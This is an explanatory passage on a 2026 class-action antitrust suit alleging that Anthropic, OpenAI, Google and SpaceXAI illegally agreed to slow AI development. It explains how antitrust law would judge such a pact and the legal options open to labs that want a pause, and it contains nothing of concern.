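On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. The alleged agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei within hours of his first essay. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior AI employees described intense pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

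The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing individual responsibility with a joint decision to hold back. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Current and former antitrust officials have mostly agreed with Altman. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Labs can probably share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, but agreeing on release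 dates or the speed of development is much riskier.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court would treat such an agreement in one of two ways. If the court saw it as a bare agreement to restrict output, it would be illegal whatever its purpose, and a safety argument would be unlikely to help. If the restriction were part of a genuine collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The plaintiffs must also prove that there was an agreement. Public statements of support on the same day are some evidence, but rivals can respond similarly to the same danger without agreeing to anything.

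The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision didn't address whether the companies had agreed to slow down.

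A freeze imposed by Congress would avoid most of this risk, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. They may also lobby together for such a freeze. The Supreme Court held in 1961, in a dispute between railroads and truckers, that antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if the legislation would hurt their rivals.

The Soviet and American delegations could promise each other to observe their limits from the day of signature, before the law bound them, but Lab A and Lab B would risk violating antitrust law if they made a similar agreement. Suppose a bill announced in January 2027 has a reference date of 1 January, and the two labs agree to stop training until Congress passes it. A court could treat their agreement like the one in a 1990 case, in which the Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly refused new cases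 until the city raised their fees, although they too were pressing for legislation. Each lab could instead make a separate commitment to the government without first discussing it with the other. Congress could protect such commitments in the bill, but the protection would not exist until the bill became law.
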